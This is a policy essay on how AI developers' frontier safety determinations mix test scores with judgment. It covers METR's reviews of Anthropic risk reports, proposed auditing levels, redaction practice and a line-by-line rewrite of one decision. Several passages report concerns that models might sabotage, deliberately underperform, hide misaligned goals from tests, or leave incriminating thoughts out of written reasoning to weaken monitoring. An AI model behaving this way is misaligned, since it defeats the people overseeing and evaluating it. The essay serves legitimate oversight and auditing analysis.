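The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure, which would have helped separate measurement from judgment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on California's.

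New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations. Like California, New York does not require companies to mark which parts of a determination are judgments.

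The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

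The companies will choose their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. That order may be unavoidable given the hurry, but auditors need standards to audit against. If the standards cover only whether a company ran its tests and followed its procedures, the company could pass its audit without an outsider examining how it reached its determination from the scores.

### Three grades for each claim

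METR has developed a way of examining that step. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and the later Opus 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR split the argument into 16 claims and gave most of them three grades:

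- **Analytical rigor:** whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the company is as confident as its evidence allows.
- **Adequacy of information:** whether the company explained its evidence clearly, or left gaps that it could easily have filled.
- **Agreement:** whether METR thinks the claim has strong support, from the company's report or from elsewhere.

Under the first two headings, METR calls an issue "significant" if it makes a claim meaningfully less certain but does not affect the main conclusion. A "critical" issue is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied almost the same scheme to Claude Opus 4.6. Counting the grades in the two reviews gives these totals:

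| | Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Opus 4.6 (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims graded | 16 | 15 |
| Significant issues with rigor | 3 | 8 |
| Significant issues with information | 3 | 0 |
| METR agreed | 14 | 9 |
| METR mostly agreed | 2 | 5 |
| METR was uncertain | 0 | 1 |

METR graded Anthropic's second report higher than the first for explaining its evidence but lower for reasoning from it. A single overall grade could have hidden both changes. The comparison is rough because the two reports made different claims about different models, and it is harder to argue that a more capable model is safe.

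METR was uncertain about one claim, that Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR judged that it had enough information about this claim but that the reasoning had significant problems, so Anthropic needed better tests or a better argument, and more disclosure would not have helped much.

As in its review of the staff survey, METR relied partly on evidence from outside the company's own case when it agreed with the conclusion about sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. It wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

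METR's grades are judgments too, and another reviewer might call a "significant" issue minor. But METR gives its reasons next to each sentence it criticises, so readers can disagree with one grade without rejecting the whole review. In 2025 it also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. STREAM asks for much the same information about biology tests.

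### What METR learned by asking questions

For the 2025 review, METR had the unredacted risk report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal critics, and samples of test data. It also sent Anthropic ten assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its dangerous abilities. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform. This is a practical version of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, except that the assumptions are written by the reviewer, who may think of some that the company takes for granted.

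The list exposed a mistake in Anthropic's first answer, which said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR probably would not have discovered this from the report alone.

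METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for the newer model. To test whether the company's answers to the list of questions were accurate, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account did not substantially contradict the answers. METR was also unable to publish the answers, so readers can see the questions but have to trust METR about how the company responded.

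For Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers reduced METR's concerns. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and it disclosed privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. People at Anthropic's request had then briefly checked those tasks, which reassured METR. Anthropic also said privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological flaws, and that the model was probably less capable at the sabotage tested than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had undiscovered flaws.

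### Who could stop METR from publishing

The terms of METR's reviews varied, and so did what Anthropic did with its powers:

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, October 2025 | unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, staff interviews | a publication review under a nondisclosure agreement | nothing |
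| Misalignment, October 2026 | the internal version of the August risk report | could veto the review or redact any part | nothing |
| Pace of AI research, November 2026 | internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | could redact any non-public information | most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In 2025, METR had only an informal understanding that Anthropic would use the publication review to prevent leaks and not to approve conclusions, and Anthropic kept to it. A year later, Anthropic had an explicit veto over the misalignment review but did not use it. In November, it used a narrower power to remove a great deal. The amount removed seems to have depended mainly on how much secret information METR had included. Readers therefore need to know both what a company had the right to remove and what it actually removed. In November, METR had the right to tell readers whether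 its findings depended on redacted material.

Reviewers who know that a company can block publication may soften their criticism in advance, even if the company never uses its veto. METR's conclusions about misalignment were unflattering, and it said that it had not changed any of them during the publication process.

METR has also tried reviewing several companies together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside a company might start operating without permission. According to the report's redaction statement, which applies to all four companies, they withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

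### The misalignment review of October 2026

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on much less information than METR's 2025 review. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

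The reviewers could not establish from Anthropic's report that the models were free of dangerous misalignment. They called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples left out of the public version also made Anthropic's monitoring, one of its main safeguards, seem weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

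The August report's conclusion that unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" is hard to check because it depends on how Anthropic combined four narrower claims. These claims concern earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, Anthropic's actual training methods, and its alignment tests. Taken separately, two of the claims led Anthropic to rate such misalignment "unlikely", and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

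The combined probability depends heavily on how independent the pieces of evidence are. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and someone who started at 50% would reach one of these figures after seeing any one piece of evidence alone. If the four pieces are independent, the person can multiply the odds, and 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 is about 0.018, or a probability of just under 2%. If all four have the same weakness, they add little to one another and the probability stays near 20%. They could share a weakness if models can tell when someone is testing them, which was one of METR's main worries about Opus 4.6. A reader cannot tell from the words "very unlikely" alone how independent Anthropic assumed its evidence to be.

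Jurkovic and colleagues expected later reviews to have different terms. Five days before they published, Anthropic had announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's risk assessors use. Anthropic gave up the right to veto what they publish. It can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

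These terms are much better than the ones for the misalignment review. Whether they work will depend partly on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories. The broader right to redact anything non-public still applied to METR's reports of 5 November, published three weeks after the announcement.

### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed turning such arrangements into a profession. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. This would require secure access to staff, governance records, training processes and the models' internal workings.

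The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's findings. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They recommend level 2, which requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation, as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

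A label like this would help readers of METR's work, because METR's name appears on reviews that deserve different amounts of trust. The October misalignment review is no better than level 1, while the November assessment resembles level 2 in several respects.

The levels describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked a company, and even an audit at the highest level would not establish whether a determination was right. Anthropic disclosed that it contacted only the five employees who gave worrying answers about Opus 4.6, so that decision was not deception. A level 4 auditor could confirm every score and every conversation and still disagree with Anthropic about whether the model was close to the threshold. Financial auditors face the same limit when they check very uncertain estimates.

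The proposal would also require every finding to state its assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. Anthropic has cleared several models by comparing them with one it had already cleared. If it later changed its mind about the first model, a rule like this would cancel the decisions that depended on it.

Brundage and colleagues also try to prevent auditors from becoming too close to their clients. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body modelled on the PCAOB to supervise the profession. Some of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that might gain business from it because they test AI systems, insure them or certify products.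 The details therefore deserve careful examination, though people with assessment experience are also the obvious ones to write such a proposal.

SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR already fails such standards. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that rules like those for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. The essay also calls METR understaffed and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

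A month after the essay appeared, Anthropic published the new terms, which remove the veto and so address part of the criticism. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so it does not depend on one evaluator. METR's reviews have been too harsh to be easily seen as favours. But the objection about authority still stands. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

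### Reasons for secrecy

Companies and their critics mostly agree that some evidence should stay private. Anthropic says it should not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their reasoning. Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

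A reviewer can check a company's reasons for redactions case by case. METR asks how much the company has redacted, whether its stated reasons are sound, whether the redactions are fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether they affect any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the 2025 redactions justified on balance. Anthropic made five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and labelled each one. METR accepted all five, but thought that Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside, and that another passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive.

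California's SB 53 requires something similar of companies themselves. A developer that redacts a document it must publish under the law has to describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full version for five years.

The November assessment is a harder case. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could speed up other developers, and Brinsa observes that METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. As a compromise for such material, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a redacted version and giving the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. An official could then check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion without publishing anything a competitor could use.

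None of these rules covers evidence that a company never put in its report. METR reviewed the five redactions for Opus 4.6, but not whether Anthropic should have published what it disclosed only in private correspondence. That correspondence included the failed scans and the flawed sabotage experiment. Neither was in the risk report, so there was nothing to redact, and the public learned of them only because METR mentioned them in its review.

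## What the cases share, and one decision rewritten with its judgments marked

No law or code yet requires an AI company to mark which parts of a determination are opinion, but companies have sometimes done so. The table below compares ten of their decisions. It shows the judgment that mattered most in each and at which of the seven points, from the wording of the threshold to the risk rating, that judgment entered.

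| Decision | Measurement | Judgment that mattered most | Who judged | Did the company mark it as judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology: safeguards as a precaution | uplift of 2.53 | Weighing: 2.53 was too close to a cut-off of 2.8 | Anthropic | Yes, without defining "close" |
| Claude Sonnet 4, biology: below the threshold | 55% and 63.5% on two virology tasks | Weighing: scores above the 50% rule-out mark did not prevent a rule-out | Anthropic | Partly. It compared the scores with the 80% mark |
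| Claude Opus 4.5, biology: below | uplift of 1.97 | Cut-off: 2 was only an early signal | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research: below | 0.6124 on a suite with a cut-off of 0.6 | Choice of test: a staff survey became the main evidence | sixteen employees, then two executives | Yes in the body, less clearly in the summary |
| Automated research, February 2026: risk "very low" | no new test | Risk rating: a model that cannot fully automate research poses very little risk | Anthropic | Yes, with "we believe" |
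| Claude Mythos 5.1, novel weapons: below | most automated benchmarks reached | Determination: four weaknesses were "disqualifying" | experts who rated the model, then Anthropic | Yes, with "in our estimation" |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology: High | two of four scores above their cut-offs | Test conditions: counting refusals as correct made it three | OpenAI | Partly. It used three wordings of different firmness |
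| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity: Critical | working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Wording: two targets were enough for "many" | OpenAI | Partly. It presented the conclusion as its belief |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyberattacks: below | enough hacking challenges solved to reach the alert threshold | Choice of test: what the challenges reveal about attackers' costs | Google DeepMind | Partly. It reported the alert separately from the verdict |
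| Anthropic's pace of research, August 2026: below | a speed-up of 1.97 on one private indicator | Determination: an estimate just under 2 meant "not yet" | Anthropic | Partly. It admitted lower confidence, but not that it might already have passed 2 |

### What the ten decisions have in common

Judgment led to stricter treatment in three of these cases and supported a finding of "below the threshold" in six. Taking discretion away from companies would therefore have mixed effects. If Anthropic had applied its cut-offs literally, it would have cleared Opus 4 in the planning trial but had to test Sonnet 4 further. The below-threshold findings deserve more scrutiny, because a mistaken one can do far more harm than a mistaken precaution. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that the frameworks should reflect this asymmetry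 by requiring companies to show that a model is safe before they scale it up or release it.

As models saturated the tests, companies relied more on opinion. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that its evaluations of long research tasks might "need to depend more on expert judgments", and this was already happening in biology. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the rule-out marks on all six computational biology tasks, so Anthropic's case that the model could not transform a state weapons programme depended on trials with human experts and on the impressions of specialists who had questioned the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but complained that everyone was now relying on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". He also thought every other company's system was worse.

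METR has the same problem with its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR has added more open-ended tasks, one of which asks models to design new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff scored the designs and considered none useful. That result is informative, but like Anthropic's survey, it is a count of opinions.

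The cut-offs were judgments too, and some of them changed. In February Anthropic lowered its warning level for critical failures in the expert virology trial from 4.5 to 1.8 out of 18. After further analysis and advice from experts, it thought the new figure better represented the obstacles people meet in a real laboratory. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, above both levels, so the change didn't affect that decision. But if experts using a future model averaged three failures, they would fall below the old warning level and not the new one.

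Companies also tended to omit caveats from a document's summary that they had included in its body. Anthropic did so for Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI did so for Astra. The August 2026 risk report is a milder case than it first appears because Anthropic told the public it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as the technology news site SiliconANGLE noted. Anthropic kept its more specific doubt private.

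FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's thresholds for AI research as "CCL not reached" (CCL stands for Critical Capability Level). Readers can't tell from this verdict whether the model was far below the thresholds or close to them. Putting the caveats in the same table as the verdict would make them harder to miss.

### The Opus 4.6 research decision, line by line

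The table below rewrites Anthropic's determination that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, along with the risk rating that followed from it. It is an illustration, not an existing standard. It draws on Anthropic's system card, the February risk report and METR's review, and "not given" marks information that is in none of them. The first row names the field each column is borrowed from.

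| Claim | Type | Source | Who judged | Confidence | Dissent | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Borrowed from medicine* | *Intelligence, accounting* | *Nuclear safety* | *Nuclear safety* | *Climate science* | *Intelligence* | *Intelligence, accounting* |
| The model scored 0.6124 on the second research suite | Measured | Private automated tests | Staff who weighted the tasks | Not given | Not given | A rerun |
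| A score below 0.6 rules the threshold out | Judged | Risk report | The suite's designer | "Conservative" | Not given | Not given |
| Staff put their productivity gain at 152% on average, with a median of 100% | Calculated from opinions | Staff survey | Sixteen employees | Answers ran from 30% to 700% | Visible in the range | New answers |
| Progress has been fairly steady for about a year | Calculated, then judged | Trend in model performance | Anthropic | Low | Not given | Not given |
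| Eleven employees thought a replacement unlikely within three months, three likely, and two already possible | Count of opinions | Staff survey | Sixteen employees | The lowest option was "<50%" | Five of sixteen | A recount |
| After follow-up, fifteen put the chance below 50% and one never directly answered | Count of opinions | Private conversations | The employees, and Anthropic for the one unclear answer | Not given | Reviewers thought the follow-up could bias answers | Not given |
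| The model fails many tasks that a new researcher would find straightforward | Judged | Records of internal use | Anthropic staff | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| The model does not cross the threshold | Judged | All of the above | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive | "More tenuous than for any previous model" | An internal critique, unpublished | "Many" yes answers across most or all research areas |
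| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Judged | Risk report | Anthropic | Not given separately from the rating | Reviewers agreed, but called the evidence inadequate | Less confidence that the model falls short |

The "type" column follows the accounting rule and classifies each entry by its weakest important input, so the average productivity gain counts as a calculation from opinions. That average also depends heavily on one person's answer. If all sixteen employees gave a figure and only one said 700%, the other fifteen averaged about 115%.

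Four of the nine lines, including the cut-off of 0.6, have nothing in the last column. These blanks are informative because Anthropic can state its confidence when it chooses to, as it did when it reported low confidence in its finding of steady progress. It gave no comparable statement for the failed research tasks, which were probably its best evidence.

Filling in the table also shows that Anthropic was inconsistent about how much weight the survey carried. In its account of the release decision, it wrote that the rule-out relied mainly on qualitative impressions of the model together with the survey, but in the chapter on autonomy it wrote that the determination "rests primarily" on the survey. A company that had to list its sources on one line would have to choose between these descriptions.

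Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard software problems. This was just under the 50% mark for an earlier and much lower checkpoint, which concerned tasks of two to eight hours. Yet it also beat a target on another test that Anthropic thought would take an expert 40 hours. Anthropic did not have to reconcile the two results because it had stopped using automated tests to rule out the capability threshold.

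### What an auditor could check

An auditor with access to the company could do something useful with every line:

| Line | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Score of 0.6124 | Rerun the suite on the same version of the model, and see whether the score stays above 0.6 when every task has equal weight |
| Cut-off of 0.6 | Find out when the designer chose it, and have some entry-level researchers take the tests |
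| Productivity gains | Read the individual answers and compare a few with records of finished work |
| Steady progress | Redraw the trend with different starting dates and benchmarks |
| First survey answers | Read the original forms, and record how Anthropic chose the sixteen and how long each had used the model |
| Answers after follow-up | Read the messages, then put the same questions to some of the eleven whom nobody contacted |
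| Failed research tasks | Draw a random sample, count the failures, and have researchers rate the difficulty without knowing how the model did |
| Determination | Read the internal critique, and confirm that both executives saw the five dissenting answers |
| Risk rating | Test whether the argument still works if models speed research up greatly without fully automating it |

Some of these checks would take minutes. The system card gives the suite's score as 0.6124, which rounds to 0.612, but the risk report gives 0.613. The difference doesn't affect any conclusion, but a source column would make such slips easy to find. The risk report's biology table contains a larger discrepancy. It lists 0.912 for Opus 4.6 on a virology task, but the system card reports that score for Opus 4.5 and 0.9 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had explained that it would substitute another model's result if it was higher,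 and it labelled the other substitutions in that column but not this one.

The version of the model also matters for the survey, because Anthropic disclosed that the answers drew partly on use of earlier versions of Opus 4.6. An auditor could ask which employees that affected. The auditor could also ask which scores depended on software the model had worked on, since Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its own tests under time pressure. The company saw no significant risk in this because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model, but it expected the problem to grow.

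An auditor could check most of the lines for definite mistakes, but could judge only whether the determination and the risk rating were reasonable. METR's review of this part of the risk report comes close to such an audit of the argument. METR graded five claims, agreeing with four and remaining uncertain about the fifth, the step from "cannot fully automate research" to "low risk". But it found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of the five.

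### "Every measurement already contains judgment"

Research on the validity of AI tests supports the objection that no line deserves the label "measured". Kasirzadeh describes a safety framework as a measurement model, a social science term for a way to estimate something nobody can observe from things people can observe. For example, a researcher might use someone's criminal record and drug use to estimate their risk of reoffending. In Anthropic's first framework, the safety level was an estimate of catastrophic risk based on test results and other indicators. Kasirzadeh would ask whether the level reflects the real risk (validity) and whether different evaluators would arrive at the same level (reliability), neither of which can be established by a precise test score.

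Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. It will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. But real attacks do not come from that set, so anyone who uses the score to predict how the model would perform in a real attack has to argue that the questions resemble one.

Anthropic's virology trial shows how much a result can depend on test conditions. Experts scored 52% with Opus 4.6 and 61% with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic described the newer model as slightly less helpful. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, which Anthropic disclosed and said might explain some of the difference. Anthropic also reported the older result differently over time, as 66.8% with 5.8 critical failures in November 2025 and as 61% with 5.6 in February, and its account of the trial did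 not explain why.

The labels can still be used despite this objection if "measured" means only that another team could reproduce the number. Any claim about what the number means should have its own line and label, as the 0.6 cut-off does. The number of days would go next to the score. Separating the claims makes the judgment inside a measurement easier to see than it is now.

This reply has two weaknesses. Outsiders cannot rerun a private test, so only an auditor can confirm that a result marked "measured" really was. The list of hidden judgments could also go on indefinitely, because somebody chose each task, wrote each question and decided how much partial credit to give. A company could sensibly limit the list to judgments that could reverse the verdict, but it would decide which those are, and it may leave out one it takes for granted.

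A company could also test reliability directly by giving the same evidence to two teams that do not confer, and publishing both verdicts. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team already critiques each capability report, but it starts from the report's conclusions.

### Labels that turn into boilerplate

Staff who have to fill in a confidence column for every model may soon start copying the previous model's entry. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card already repeats a passage from the Opus 4.5 card about how difficult confident rule-outs were becoming, and again calls the biology rule-out "less clear" than Anthropic would like. Both statements were probably still true, but someone who had read them in November could not tell from them whether the position had worsened. Anthropic's wording about AI research, "more tenuous than for any previous model", was more useful because it made a comparison.

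Specific columns are harder to fill with stock phrases. The dissent column requires a number and a reason, and the column for what would change the verdict requires a result that could occur. An auditor could also compare successive tables. If a model is much more capable than the last one but the cells are identical, the company should have to explain why.

But a company can be specific and still commit itself to very little. Anthropic's entry in the last column for Opus 4.6 is "many" yes answers, but five out of sixteen evidently did not count as many. A company could set a condition that no plausible result would meet, and the table would still look complete. The raters who applied the American intelligence standard noticed a similar problem when they found themselves rewarding reports for their headings. Only a reviewer who understands the tests can tell whether a plausible result could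 meet a condition, so the table needs such a reviewer to work well.

### Numbers that look firmer than they are

If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had written "12%" in the confidence column, readers might have taken it for a calculation. They might already make the same mistake with Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8. Kasirzadeh raises a related worry about the figures that define a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. If these figures aren't rigorously justified, a company could argue for higher ones to get its model classified as less risky.

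Vague wording has risks too. The "<50%" option on Anthropic's form hid more than a rough percentage would have. A range such as "5–25%, judged" shows readers both how unsure the company is and that the figure is an opinion. Some of these figures would also be testable. The survey was about what would be possible within three months, so by May 2026 Anthropic could have checked whether anyone had built the tools its respondents had in mind.

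This works less well once people quote the number outside the table. When METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported in its summary line that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary omitted METR's range and its restriction to well-specified tasks, and it changed the baseline. Putting the range in the same sentence as the estimate would help, but a company cannot make other people quote the whole sentence.

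The most important figures also cannot be tested. If a catastrophe does not happen, nobody can observe whether its probability was 0.1% or 5%. Stating a risk rating as a number would make the company's opinion clearer, but nobody could hold the company to account for it the way they can a weather forecaster.

### The legal cost of candour

Company lawyers would probably object most to the dissent column. If a model later caused serious harm, a record that five of sixteen employees had disagreed would help anyone suing the company. Anthropic already keeps its safety documents somewhat apart from its legal ones. In a footnote to its February risk report, it explained that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance frameworks. Since it sold shares to the public in November, it also has more shareholders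 who can sue over misleading statements.

In some respects the law favours candour, as California's good-faith exception does. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in the documents a company files before selling shares is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors, however, if the company leaves out important facts about how it was formed. By that reasoning, "we judge that the model falls short, and five of sixteen staff first answered otherwise" is easier to defend than "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold.

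That protection is weakest after a disaster, when a company needs it most. A court would then decide whether the opinion had been reasonable, and written dissent is evidence that the company had been warned. A cautious company might respond by surveying fewer people, or by discussing doubts in meetings where nobody takes notes. Its table would then show less dissent, and the company would know less about its own model.

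Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring every developer to fill in the column, so that a company with recorded dissent would not stand out. They could also let companies publish the number of dissenters and their reasons while giving the names only to an auditor. Neither step would stop a court from ordering a company to hand over the full record.
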